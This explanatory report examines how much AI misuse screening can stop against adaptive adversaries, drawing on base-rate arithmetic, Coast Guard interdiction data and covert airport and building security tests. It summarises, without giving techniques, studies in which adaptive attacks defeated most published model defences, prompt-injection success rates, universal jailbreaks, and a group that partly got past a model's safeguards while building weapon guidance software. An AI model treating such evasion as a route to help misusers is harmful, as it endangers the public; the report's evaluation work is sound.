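# How much AI misuse can screening stop when adversaries adapt?

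## What is misuse screening, and what would a ceiling on it mean?

Misuse screening means checking what people ask an AI model to do, and what the model produces in reply, to stop the small share of requests and replies that would help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or do other serious harm. AI developers use it alongside training the model itself to refuse such requests. Both safeguards matter more as models become more capable. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI safeguards by an international group of researchers.

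Screening is much older than AI. Customs officers search containers for drugs, airport staff search bags for weapons, and companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. In each case, some of the people being screened are adaptive adversaries, who learn how a screen behaves and change their approach to get past it. The screening ceiling is the most misuse that screening can realistically stop once those adversaries have adapted.

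### How a screen works

A screen takes a stream of mostly harmless items, scores each one for how suspicious it looks, and acts on those whose scores reach a threshold. In AI screening, the score usually comes from a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. The action can be a block, a warning, a human review or an account closure.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe misuse screening for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their monitor rates how suspicious an agent's steps are from 1 to 10 and raises a flag the first time a score reaches the threshold. They also ask whether the flag comes in time. If an agent has already sent stolen data to an outsider, a correct flag one message later can't recover the data, though most tests would still count it as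 a success.

Four numbers describe how well a screen does. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful in the first place, and precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real. Precision follows from the other three:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

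When the base rate of misuse is tiny, false positives can far outnumber true positives. In an invented example, an AI service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier has a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. It catches 90 of the 100, but it also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000. Reviewers face about 10,090 flags, and fewer than 1% of them are real misuse.

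A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more misuse. Suppose it cuts the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, while the detection rate falls to 60%. The service then has about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly 6% of its flags are correct, but 40 cases of misuse get through instead of 10. To make half the flags correct and still catch 90 cases, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about nine in a million.

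Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. Under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and it may have to be lower than anyone can achieve.

Measurements on AI systems fit the argument. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines classifiers meant to detect when an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. One of them rated a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random clean one 87.9% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts were true. That base rate is a hundred times the one in the invented example.

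Precision also depended on how closely the harmless traffic resembled attacks. At the 2% base rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A service with many virologists or security engineers among its customers should probably expect precision closer to 3.9%.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI was serving over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. A false positive rate of 0.1% on that traffic would mean 2 million false alarms a day. Benchmarks often allow much higher rates. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a setting that flags just under 10% of harmless runs. This is a fair way to rank monitors, but it would produce about a million false alarms in the invented service. They point out that misuse, which is common in a benchmark built to study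 it, is rare in the world.

Whether the base-rate problem makes screening pointless depends on what happens after a flag. Schneier, in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, comes close to calling airport programmes that try to detect hostile intent pointless. He assumes that one person in a million is a terrorist about to commit a crime, and calls tests for events that rare useless. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false too, but people put up with them because the nuisance is small compared with the danger of a fire. Running a second automatic check on ten thousand flags is a modest expense, but closing ten thousand accounts would be a scandal if nearly all of them belonged to innocent customers.

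### Three quantities that go by the same name

"The screen stops 95%" can mean at least three things: that it blocks 95% of individual attempts, that it reduces total misuse by 95%, or that one determined adversary has a 95% chance of failing in the end. These figures can be very different for the same screen.

The first and the last differ because an adversary can try repeatedly. If a screen stops each try 95% of the time, and the tries are independent, the chance that all 20 tries fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the adversary has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

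| Share of single tries stopped | Chance that at least one of 20 tries passes | Chance that at least one of 100 tries passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a thousand people each want one harmful answer from a model whose screen stops 95% of tries. Nine hundred of them try once and give up, and about 45 succeed. The other hundred keep going for up to 20 tries, and about 64 succeed. The screen has stopped 95% of all attempts but 89% of the flow, since 891 of the thousand people leave with nothing. It has a 36% chance of stopping any one of the persistent hundred. If another 500 people instead use an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run without the developer's screening), the share of the total flow stopped drops to 59%, although the screen hasn't changed.

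Published figures move between these meanings without much warning. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten tries get past safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, that would correspond to a screen that stops about 93% of single tries. Both numbers are fair descriptions of one defence, and they leave a reader with opposite impressions. (The figure comes from tests of prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads. It is a guide to the arithmetic, and a poor guide to how often users themselves succeed in misusing a model.)

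Treating tries as independent is convenient but usually wrong. Someone who repeats the same request may get the same refusal every time, in which case 20 tries are little more likely to succeed than one. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance than the table shows. Developers can also close accounts, which limits how many tries a person gets.

Repetition can also help the screener. Suppose a project needs ten separate harmful answers, the classifier flags each request half the time, and a single flag triggers an investigation. If the flags are independent, the chance of finishing the project unnoticed is about one in a thousand. A classifier that is mediocre at detecting single harmful requests can therefore be good at detecting the people who make them, provided that the harm takes many requests and somebody follows up the flags.

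The share of requests that safeguards block is a poor guide to the outcome, as one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. A group in northern Yemen used the company's Claude models to write guidance software for weapons. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group. By then the group had also built a simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude.

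### Why a detection rate describes the past

Measuring a detection rate requires a set of harmful examples collected before the test. A static test runs the screen on that fixed set and counts the flags. It measures how well the screen would do against people who haven't changed their behavior since the set was collected.

The detection rate of a misuse screen depends partly on how people respond to the screen, so it can fall when they change their approach, even if the classifier stays the same. Detection rates are more predictive in medicine, where much of the vocabulary of screening comes from, because tumours don't change in response to a better scanner. A rate measured on last year's patients is therefore a good guide to next year's.

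A defence that stops nearly every attack in a fixed test set can give almost no protection against an attacker who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers had ample computing power, and the test measured only whether each defence could hold, so it does not show how many real adversaries would make the effort.

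The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes a game of "cat and mouse" between developers and adversaries. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they patch known weaknesses while adversaries look for new ones. Pramod and colleagues give a more basic reason to distrust benchmark scores. Nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, so any benchmark is easier than real-world conditions, and its results probably overstate safety.

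Static tests are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, show whether an update has broken something, and give a fair picture of how a screen handles people who don't try to get round it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, treats them as one kind of evidence among several. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists them separately from red-teaming, in which authorised testers act as adversaries to find weaknesses.

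### Who is on the other side

Screening stops less misuse when adversaries adapt, and how much less depends on who they are. A casual user asks once or twice, perhaps out of curiosity or anger, and gives up when refused. A skilled individual has technical knowledge and some free time. An organised group, such as a criminal gang, can divide the work, pay for accounts, and expect refusals and keep trying. A state can do all of that, and also has specialists and the means to run its own models.

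Real cases cover most of this range. The operations Anthropic reported disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026 involved suspected state-sponsored groups, profit-seeking criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. The company says the sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards.

Technical skill may be a poor way to sort them, however. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Account holders' technical skill correlated only weakly, at 0.28, with the rest of the risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic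 caught and could describe in detail, so it leaves out the undetected users that a ceiling on screening concerns.

For screening, the more useful differences between adversaries are probably in their persistence, money and access to alternatives. The International AI Safety Report similarly says that when a hosting site takes down an open-weight model, many casual malicious users lose access to it, while motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Rescorla thinks that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because they can switch to open-weight models if they accept somewhat weaker results and pay for their own computing.

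### What a ceiling depends on

The ceiling is an empirical estimate that cannot be calculated from a classifier's design alone. It changes with the adversary, the harm and the number of false alarms a society will tolerate.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how the adversary enters the calculation. They set out how a developer might argue that the risk from a model is acceptably low, and they measure safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. In slightly simplified form, their estimate of yearly harm is

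risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time adversaries are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards act on p(t): every hour spent on getting past them delays the project, so the same chance of success comes later. Whether that prevents anything depends on f(t). Three extra weeks of work will defeat someone who would have quit after two, and will hardly trouble an organisation that has set aside a year.

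Their example is about novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They define a serious attempt as one that lasts more than two weeks. A novice who makes such an attempt is much more determined than a casual user and much weaker than a state, so an estimate for this group should not be applied to either.

The type of harm matters because some projects need weeks of help and others need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of argument is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause great damage. They simulate the appearance of a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards for many harmful requests. With their illustrative settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer who can respond within one month has enough time. A one-month response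 would be too late for a harm that takes only days to carry out.

The ceiling also depends on how many false alarms people will accept. In 1968 the World Health Organization published principles for deciding when to screen a population for disease, and the Cato Institute, a US think tank, has applied them to airport security. The principles cover a test's validity, reliability, yield and cost, and whether the population accepts it. Acceptance determines where a service can set its threshold. People might tolerate the 10,000 false alarms in the invented example if the 90 catches were attempts to start a pandemic. They would be much less patient if the catches were 90 phishing emails, and the service would have to raise its threshold, which would let more misuse through and lower the ceiling for the same classifier.

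Any estimate also goes out of date. After release, the people who can look for weaknesses far outnumber any red team, and they share what they find. The AI Security Institute therefore advises developers to state which adversaries they have in mind and to repeat their assessments as new jailbreaks appear. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing for as long as the AI model is in use. They describe the parameters of their own estimation model as highly uncertain, but they warn against assuming the worst, because repeated false alarms would burden developers without improving safety.

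## How much contraband does interdiction stop?

Customs services and coast guards have long tried to stop smugglers, and some of them publish an estimate of how well they do. The usual figure is an interdiction rate, the share of a smuggled flow that authorities seize or destroy. It is the nearest thing in older kinds of screening to the share of total misuse that AI screening stops. One of the best documented is the US Coast Guard's rate for cocaine at sea, which ranged from 3.7% to 11.2% between fiscal years 2015 and 2024. (A US fiscal year starts in the October before the year it is named after.)

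Those percentages can't be carried over as a ceiling for AI screening, because they depend heavily on how many ships the Coast Guard has and on how officials estimate a flow of contraband they mostly don't see.

### How the Coast Guard builds its rate

The Coast Guard's main measure of its drug work is the removal rate:

removal rate = cocaine removed ÷ known flow of cocaine

Cocaine counts as removed if Coast Guard crews seize it, or if they see smugglers throw it overboard, sink it or destroy it because of the crews' actions. In fiscal 2017 the Coast Guard removed 224 tonnes of cocaine by this measure but brought only 156 tonnes aboard its ships, even though the count of seizures covers more of the ocean.

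The known flow is all the cocaine that US agencies know or suspect went through the transit zone on noncommercial vessels, such as speedboats and fishing boats. It excludes cocaine hidden in commercial cargo. The transit zone is six million square miles of smuggling routes in the eastern Pacific and the Caribbean. The estimate comes from the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, where agencies record drug movements across the Western Hemisphere. The agencies meet every quarter to reconcile their seizure figures.

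The yearly results below come from *Actions Needed to Improve Maritime Interdictions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. We calculated the known flow column from these results by dividing tonnes removed by the removal rate and rounding to the nearest hundred.

| Fiscal year | Target | Removal rate | Tonnes removed | Implied known flow (tonnes) | Ship and aircraft hours on drug work |
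|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13.7% | 11.2% | 144 | 1,300 | 99,000 |
| 2016 | 11.5% | 7.0% | 197 | 2,800 | 92,000 |
| 2017 | 11.5% | 8.0% | 224 | 2,800 | 100,000 |
| 2018 | 10% | 7.2% | 206 | 2,900 | 96,000 |
| 2019 | 10% | 9.4% | 206 | 2,200 | 84,000 |
| 2020 | 10% | 7.4% | 145 | 2,000 | 82,000 |
| 2021 | 10% | 6.4% | 171 | 2,700 | 72,000 |
| 2022 | 10% | 5.1% | 139 | 2,700 | 49,000 |
| 2023 | 7.5% | 3.7% | 93 | 2,500 | 28,000 |
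| 2024 | 7.5% | 4.0% | 106 | 2,700 | 35,000 |

The Coast Guard missed its target in all ten years. It lowered the target three times to make it more attainable, and in 2023 it still reached just under half of it.

The U.S. Coast Guard used to aim higher. In a planning document from the late 1990s, it reported seizing an average of 8.7% of the cocaine on noncommercial sea routes in fiscal 1995 to 1997, and set a target of 18% by 2002. None of its results from 2015 to 2024 came close to 18%, even though they measure removal, which is a more generous count than seizure. The same document also reported a smuggler success rate of 71% for fiscal 1995. This was the cocaine that got into the United States by these routes, as a share of what smugglers would have sent if nothing had deterred them. The 71% figure makes the Coast Guard look much more effective than the 8.7% seizure rate does, partly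 because its baseline includes shipments that smugglers were deterred from sending, which nobody can count directly.

### How much of the shortfall comes from adaptation

Coast Guard officials told GAO that the service missed its targets partly because criminal organisations had adapted their tactics to avoid detection. Most of the many other reasons had nothing to do with smugglers. Cutters (the Coast Guard's larger ships) and aircraft were often out of service, their replacements were years late, and at the end of fiscal 2024 the service was 8.5% short of the enlisted people it needed. According to Fox News, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that vessels had been unavailable for a combined 2,000 days over three years.

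A 4% removal rate reflects an understaffed screen that watches a small part of a very large ocean. Cutters in port can't catch even predictable smugglers, so the rate doesn't measure how well a fully working screen would do against people who are trying to beat it. An AI developer has a great advantage over the Coast Guard because it can run a classifier on every conversation. But a smuggler has to move a heavy cargo across the sea, where a patrol might come across it, while someone who wants a harmful answer may be able to ask a different AI model in private.

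The Coast Guard also works with Joint Interagency Task Force-South, a US military command that uses ships, aircraft and intelligence from several countries to find smugglers and then hands them to law enforcement. According to task force data cited by GAO, partner nations accounted for 67% of drug interdictions in fiscal 2023. If the Coast Guard made all the remaining interdictions, and the loads were of similar size, then everyone together stopped about 11% of the known flow that year, compared with the Coast Guard's 3.7%. This estimate is very rough, but it is a useful warning against treating one agency's rate as the total share of cocaine stopped, especially since police and customs officers seize more of it before it reaches the sea and after it lands.

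The table suggests that more patrols would have raised the removal rate, though less than in proportion. The known flow was about the same in 2016 and 2022, at 2,800 and 2,700 tonnes. The Coast Guard spent 47% fewer hours on drug work in 2022, but its removal rate fell by only 27%, from 7.0% to 5.1%. One possible explanation is that commanders with few ships send them after the best leads first, so the hours they give up are the least productive ones. Another is that Coast Guard boarding teams also work from allied ships, whose hours are not in the table. Comparing two years picked from a series of ten can't establish the effect of patrols, but diminishing returns would be unsurprising, and they would mean that doubling the effort less than doubles the removals.

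### What extra ships bought, and what they cost

The Coast Guard came closer to running an experiment when it moved ships from one kind of screening to another. From 2021, crises in Haiti and Cuba drove the highest maritime migration to the United States in more than 30 years. Known migrant flow averaged about 8,200 people a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, then rose to about 34,000 in each of 2022 and 2023. The Coast Guard began a surge operation in August 2022 and sent 80 cutters to it over the next two years. It had regularly scheduled 13 of them for migrant work, redirected 38 from other missions, and used a mix of both for the other 29.

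Known flow is probably more complete for people than for cocaine. It includes migrants whom any authority caught at sea or on land, those who turned back, those who were seen but not caught, and those who died or probably died. It still leaves out landings that nobody noticed.

Between fiscal 2021 and 2023, the Coast Guard increased its ship and aircraft hours on migrant interdiction by 66%, or about 47,000 hours. The share of known migrants it interdicted rose from 24.7% to 37.2%, even as the number of people attempting the crossing more than doubled. If the share had stayed at 24.7%, the Coast Guard would have interdicted about 4,200 fewer people in 2023. That probably understates the effect of the extra hours, since without them the increase in attempts would have lowered the share.

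Even so, 37% was well below the 61% that the Coast Guard reported for 2016, when it used far fewer hours on a much smaller flow. High volume can overwhelm patrols but not a classifier, which scores the millionth conversation as easily as the first. It can still overwhelm the people who review the classifier's flags.

The 37% also counts only the migrants that one agency stopped. Other US agencies and foreign partners stopped many of the rest. The share of known migrants who landed in the United States was 26% in 2021, about 12% in 2022 and about 13% in 2023.

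The Coast Guard shifted ships from drug work to migrant work. Between 2021 and 2023, hours spent on drug work fell by 62%, or about 45,000 hours, and hours spent on migrant work rose by nearly the same number. Drug seizures fell from 218 to 112. The Coast Guard supplied 96% of the cutter support that the joint task force requested in 2021, but only half in 2023. The removal rate for cocaine fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. Had it stayed at 6.4%, the Coast Guard would have removed roughly 68 more tonnes in 2023, although broken-down cutters also account for some of that loss.

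The Coast Guard diverted ships from other missions too. In three districts it redirected every major-cutter patrol planned for fisheries that year, and it used some of the ships that maintain navigation buoys to hold migrants. Its officials defended the choice by saying that migrant interdiction is partly a life-saving mission, since many of the boats were overloaded or unseaworthy. That seems reasonable. It also means that an interdiction rate can fall by two-fifths because officials have a more urgent mission, even if smugglers do nothing new.

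### Finding a smuggler and failing to stop one

A removal rate reflects success at two separate tasks, finding smugglers and reaching them in time. The Department of Homeland Security's *U.S. Coast Guard Seizes Over 25,000 Pounds of Cocaine in Six Days* (2026) describes one successful week that involved both. A patrol aircraft spotted a speedboat south of Costa Rica, and the cutter Tampa sent a helicopter and a small boat to intercept it. A few days later, the Tampa's helicopter found another suspected smuggler, and the crews noticed a second one on the way. By the end of the week, the ship had seized 11.5 tonnes of cocaine, about 12% of what the whole Coast Guard seized in fiscal 2024. If the Tampa had been unavailable, the aircraft might still have found the first boat, but the boat might have escaped.

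The Coast Guard uses the same fleet to police smuggling and illegal fishing. The Maritime Executive's *Audit Coast Guard Is Only Catching One Fifth of IUU Fishing Suspects* reports an inspector general's finding that, in fiscal 2023 and 2024, the Coast Guard intercepted only about one in five of the illegal fishing vessels it detected in waters where the United States controls fishing rights. The other 79% got away because no ship or aircraft was available to pursue them. The official target was only 40%.

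All of those vessels had been detected, and the outcome was still poor. An AI developer can avoid losing four-fifths of its detections this way by blocking suspicious answers automatically. It can still lose them when the response depends on people, for example when a flag is supposed to lead to an investigation of the account and nobody has time to open one.

Coast Guard officials think the removal rate is a poor measure of their work, and the service has added four others since fiscal 2021. These measure things such as the quality of the targeting information crews receive and the number of interdictions a ship makes per week on patrol. They are fairer to a captain who does well with too few ships. But they don't measure how much cocaine gets through, and the service could improve on all four while stopping a smaller share of the cocaine.

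### Why a record year may not mean a better screen

The Coast Guard seized a record amount of cocaine in fiscal 2025. U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard sets historic record with amount of cocaine seized in FY25* (2025) reports a total of nearly 510,000 pounds (about 231 tonnes), more than three times the annual average it gives of 167,000 pounds (76 tonnes). The yearly seizures that GAO lists for 2015 to 2024 average about 110 tonnes, so the 2025 total is roughly double the recent average and 48% above the highest of those ten years.

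The service's acting commandant said that the amount "shows we are defeating narco-terrorist and cartel operations". It might, but the announcement contained no estimate of the flow, and the conclusion doesn't follow without one. If the known flow was still about 2,700 tonnes, 231 tonnes would be 8.6% of it. If the flow had grown to 3,500 tonnes, the share would be 6.6%, which is close to the rate in 2021. If it had shrunk to 2,000 tonnes, the share would be nearly 12%, better than in any year in the table. (Counting cocaine that smugglers dumped would raise all three.)

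The older figures show that this is a practical worry. The Coast Guard removed about 144 tonnes of cocaine in both 2015 and 2020, but its removal rate was 11.2% in 2015 and 7.4% in 2020. In 2017 it removed 224 tonnes, more than twice its target of 100, but missed its removal rate target by three and a half percentage points.

The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Reports Best Year Ever for Cocaine Interdiction* (2025) attributes the record to heavier patrols and a continuing boom in cocaine production. Both explanations are plausible, but it's impossible to tell from seizures alone how much each contributed. If interdiction stops a constant 8% of the flow, seizures double when the flow doubles, even though screening hasn't improved. Seizures may also increase production, if producers make more to replace what they lose. When seizures and production rise together for years, we can conclude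 only that seizures at that level have not stopped production from growing.

A fall in seizures is just as ambiguous. In August 2025 the Coast Guard began Operation Pacific Viper, sending extra forces to the eastern Pacific. In less than three months they seized over 100,000 pounds of drugs, about 1,600 pounds a day, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). By late September 2026 the operation's total had passed 260,000 pounds, so the pace over the following eleven months or so must have been closer to 500 pounds a day. Smugglers may have given up, which would be a success. But the same drop could have occurred because they moved to other routes or got better at hiding, or because the Coast Guard sent some of the ships elsewhere.

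### The flow that nobody sees

Known flow leaves out whatever the authorities neither saw nor suspected. An invented example shows what this does to a rate. Suppose that authorities remove 200 tonnes of a known flow of 2,000 tonnes, which gives a rate of 10%. If another 500 tonnes went past unseen, the whole flow was 2,500 tonnes and the true rate was 8%. In general,

true rate = measured rate × (known flow ÷ whole flow)

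Adaptation makes this worse, because the smugglers who adapt best are the ones who drop out of the known flow. In the example's next year, the whole flow is still 2,500 tonnes, but smugglers have moved 1,000 tonnes from routes that the authorities watch to one that they don't. The known flow is now 1,000 tonnes, and the authorities remove 150 of them. Their measured rate has risen from 10% to 15%, while the true rate has fallen from 8% to 6%. Everybody involved could report the measured rate honestly and believe that the screen was improving.

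Production estimates give an independent check on the flow, because smugglers can't move more cocaine than is produced. The Maritime Executive puts Colombia's output at 1,800 tonnes in 2022, but the Coast Guard's figures imply a known flow of about 2,700 tonnes in fiscal 2022, on noncommercial vessels in one part of the world. Other countries would have to produce a great deal to fill the gap, especially since some cocaine travels by land, by air or in commercial cargo. The production estimate may be too low, or the known flow may be too high, because the database includes suspected loads and might count some cocaine twice as it passes from one boat to another. If the real flow on these routes was 1,400 tonnes, the Coast Guard removed about 10% of it that year, not 5.1%. Undetected shipments make the true rate lower than the published one and overcounting makes it higher, so the published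 rate is only a rough estimate.

Comparing seizures directly with production avoids the database but introduces a purity problem. Officials usually weigh seized cocaine as they find it, including anything traffickers have mixed in, whereas production estimates usually refer to pure cocaine. The 225 tonnes that The Maritime Executive reports for the record year equal 12.5% of Colombian output of 1,800 tonnes. If the seized cocaine was 80% pure, a figure assumed here for illustration, it contained 180 tonnes of the drug and the ratio drops to 10%. The correction matters more for seizures near the end of the supply chain, where dealers have usually diluted the product. Since Colombian output was rising steeply after 2022, both ratios are probably too high for 2025.

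An AI developer needs the same two numbers to work out what share of misuse it stops, but the second, the total amount of misuse, is harder to estimate. Officials can survey coca fields and track street prices to estimate roughly how much cocaine they miss. A person who gets a harmful answer from a model and keeps quiet about it may leave no evidence outside the developer's logs, where the conversation will look harmless. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity are like drug seizures, in that they count only what was caught. Most known AI misuse is known because screens flagged it, so a rate based on known misuse would be close to 100% and would mean very little. Covert tests are one way to measure how much screening catches, because the testers know exactly how many prohibited items they sent.

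## What do undercover tests of security checkpoints show?

In covert tests, authorised testers try to get prohibited items past a working control. The number of attempts is therefore known, unlike the total flow the Coast Guard faces. The best-known results come from US airports, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers. In 2015, testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 trials. That figure was leaked and comes from a small set of trials, so it supports only limited conclusions.

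### Three rounds of airport tests

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, sends auditors through airport checkpoints to see what screeners catch. ABC News reported in June 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. Its article, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), attributed the figure to officials briefed on the inspector general's report.

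The official account confirms that screeners did badly in 2015 but gives no failure rate, because the results are secret. The 95% figure comes from the press. Inspector General Roth (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling" in *TSA*, his testimony to Congress that November. His auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes and found consistent results. He blamed the technology, TSA's procedures and human error. The Washington Times treated these results as a separate, later round, but they are probably from the same tests, because Roth's account of how the department responded matches the one ABC gave in June.

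The 2017 failure rate of about 80% is even less well supported. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017), a source said that screening had failed more than half the time. ABC introduced the 80% figure by asking whether that was the failure rate, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source also said that TSA had improved since 2015. The official summary, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), lists weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations, but gives no failure rate.

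No failure rate has leaked from the most recent round of tests. The inspector general issued a classified audit on November 1, 2025, and by late March 2026 TSA still had not sent its formal response, due within 90 days, according to internal letters described in CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of whom led TSA. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at the time of the audit, had told Congress that all the recommendations were already in place, but the inspector general wrote in March that his office had seen no evidence of this.

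### What three catches in 70 can tell

A covert test estimates how often a screen catches a particular kind of item, carried in a particular way by a particular kind of person. In 2015 the screeners caught three of 70 items, or 4%. With so few trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 12% (the 95% confidence interval).

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but trials at one airport share the same staff, managers and machines. Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent trials the real ones are worth:

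effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per airport, and ρ is how much results at the same airport resemble each other, from 0 (no more than results at different airports) to 1 (completely). With 70 trials spread evenly over eight airports, m is almost 9. If ρ were 0.1, for illustration, the 70 trials would be as informative as about 39 independent ones, and the top of the interval would rise from 12% to about 16%, which is still a very poor detection rate.

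A bigger problem is that the interval describes smuggling in general only if the trials resemble a random sample of real attempts. Nobody has a list of those attempts to sample from. Testers choose what to carry and where, and they often probe points they already suspect are weak, so their results describe those points.

TSA has used this argument in its own defence. Fishel and colleagues quote John Pistole, who ran the agency in 2013, calling its red team "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. Roth's testimony makes the argument hard to apply to the 2015 tests. He said that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, and that they tested the whole checkpoint under real conditions rather than selected parts of it. If so, an ordinary person with a fake weapon and a plan could expect to be caught roughly 4% of the time, and a trained adversary might be caught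 less often. The 4% figure still isn't the detection rate for all the prohibited items passengers bring, since many passengers have forgotten what is in their bags.

Tests of weak points can also be more informative than a random sample. Suppose there are ten ways to carry an item through a checkpoint, and screeners catch 90% of attempts by nine of them and 10% by the tenth. If smugglers choose at random, the checkpoint stops 82% of attempts. If they learn which way is weakest and always use it, the checkpoint stops 10%. Testing only the tenth way would badly understate the average catch rate, but it would better predict the catch rate against smugglers who adapt.

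A larger sample doesn't remove the difficulty. Testing an AI classifier on thousands of requests gives a very narrow interval, but that interval applies only to the kinds of request tested.

Comparisons between years need care for the same reason. If the 2017 round also had 70 trials, an 80% failure rate would mean that screeners caught 14, or 20%, with an interval of about 11% to 31%. That barely overlaps with the 2015 interval, so luck alone would be unlikely to explain the improvement. But the 2017 tests may have been easier, and outsiders can't check because both sets of scenarios are secret.

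### Tests with published numbers

The Federal Protective Service, another part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees about 13,000 contract guards who screen visitors to federal buildings. Its test results are public. For GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators ran 27 tests at 14 buildings, each time carrying a bag that held a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. Guards found the item in 14 of the tests. GAO also reviewed records of 529 tests that the service had run on its own guards in fiscal years 2020 to 2023. It discarded 41 unclear ones and found that guards had missed the item in about half of the other 488. In an earlier set of 53 tests, which GAO reported in 2010, guards caught 18 items.

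GAO ran its newest tests at medical facilities for veterans. Staff at all 30 locations missed a multi-tool with a prohibited blade, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026).

| Tests | Items caught | Share caught | 95% interval | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports, 2015 | 3 of 70 | 4% | 1% to 12% | Leak to ABC News |
| Federal buildings, reported 2010 | 18 of 53 | 34% | 22% to 48% | Official |
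| Federal buildings, 2020–2023 | About half of 488 | About 50% | About 45% to 55% | Official |
| Federal buildings, GAO's own tests | 14 of 27 | 52% | 32% to 71% | Official |
| Veterans' medical facilities, reported 2026 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 12% | Official |

The intervals are calculated from the counts as if the tests were independent random samples, which they weren't. GAO hand-picked the federal buildings it tested and warned that its results do not apply to all federal buildings. Still, its tests and the service's much larger set had nearly the same results, which is more reassuring than either set alone.

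The 0% rate at the veterans' facilities mostly reflects a lack of screening. Only two of the 30 buildings had metal detectors. One was not in use, and the other went off but officers did not respond. The rate is therefore misleading without a description of the screening, and averaging it with the airport results would be a mistake.

Guards at federal buildings found more than 750,000 prohibited items over the same four years in which they missed about half of the service's test items. Pepper spray and pocketknives are legal in many places, and plenty of visitors probably don't know that they can't bring them into a tax office. These visitors have little reason to hide what they are carrying, so guards may find far more than half of their items. Undercover testers are trying to get items past the guards, so we can't infer from the tests that visitors brought in another 750,000 items undetected.

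### When an agency tests itself

TSA also runs its own covert tests, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined their design. One TSA office, Security Operations, tested whether screeners followed procedures and left most of the testing to staff at local airports. A second office, Inspection, looked for weaknesses in any part of the system, including the equipment and the procedures themselves.

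Tests run by local staff overstated how well screeners performed. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated these tests, and screeners did worse. TSA then began sending testers from headquarters to run the same scenarios as the local teams. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The detection rates are secret, but in each of three six-month periods headquarters testers recorded lower rates at checkpoints than local testers did, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results.

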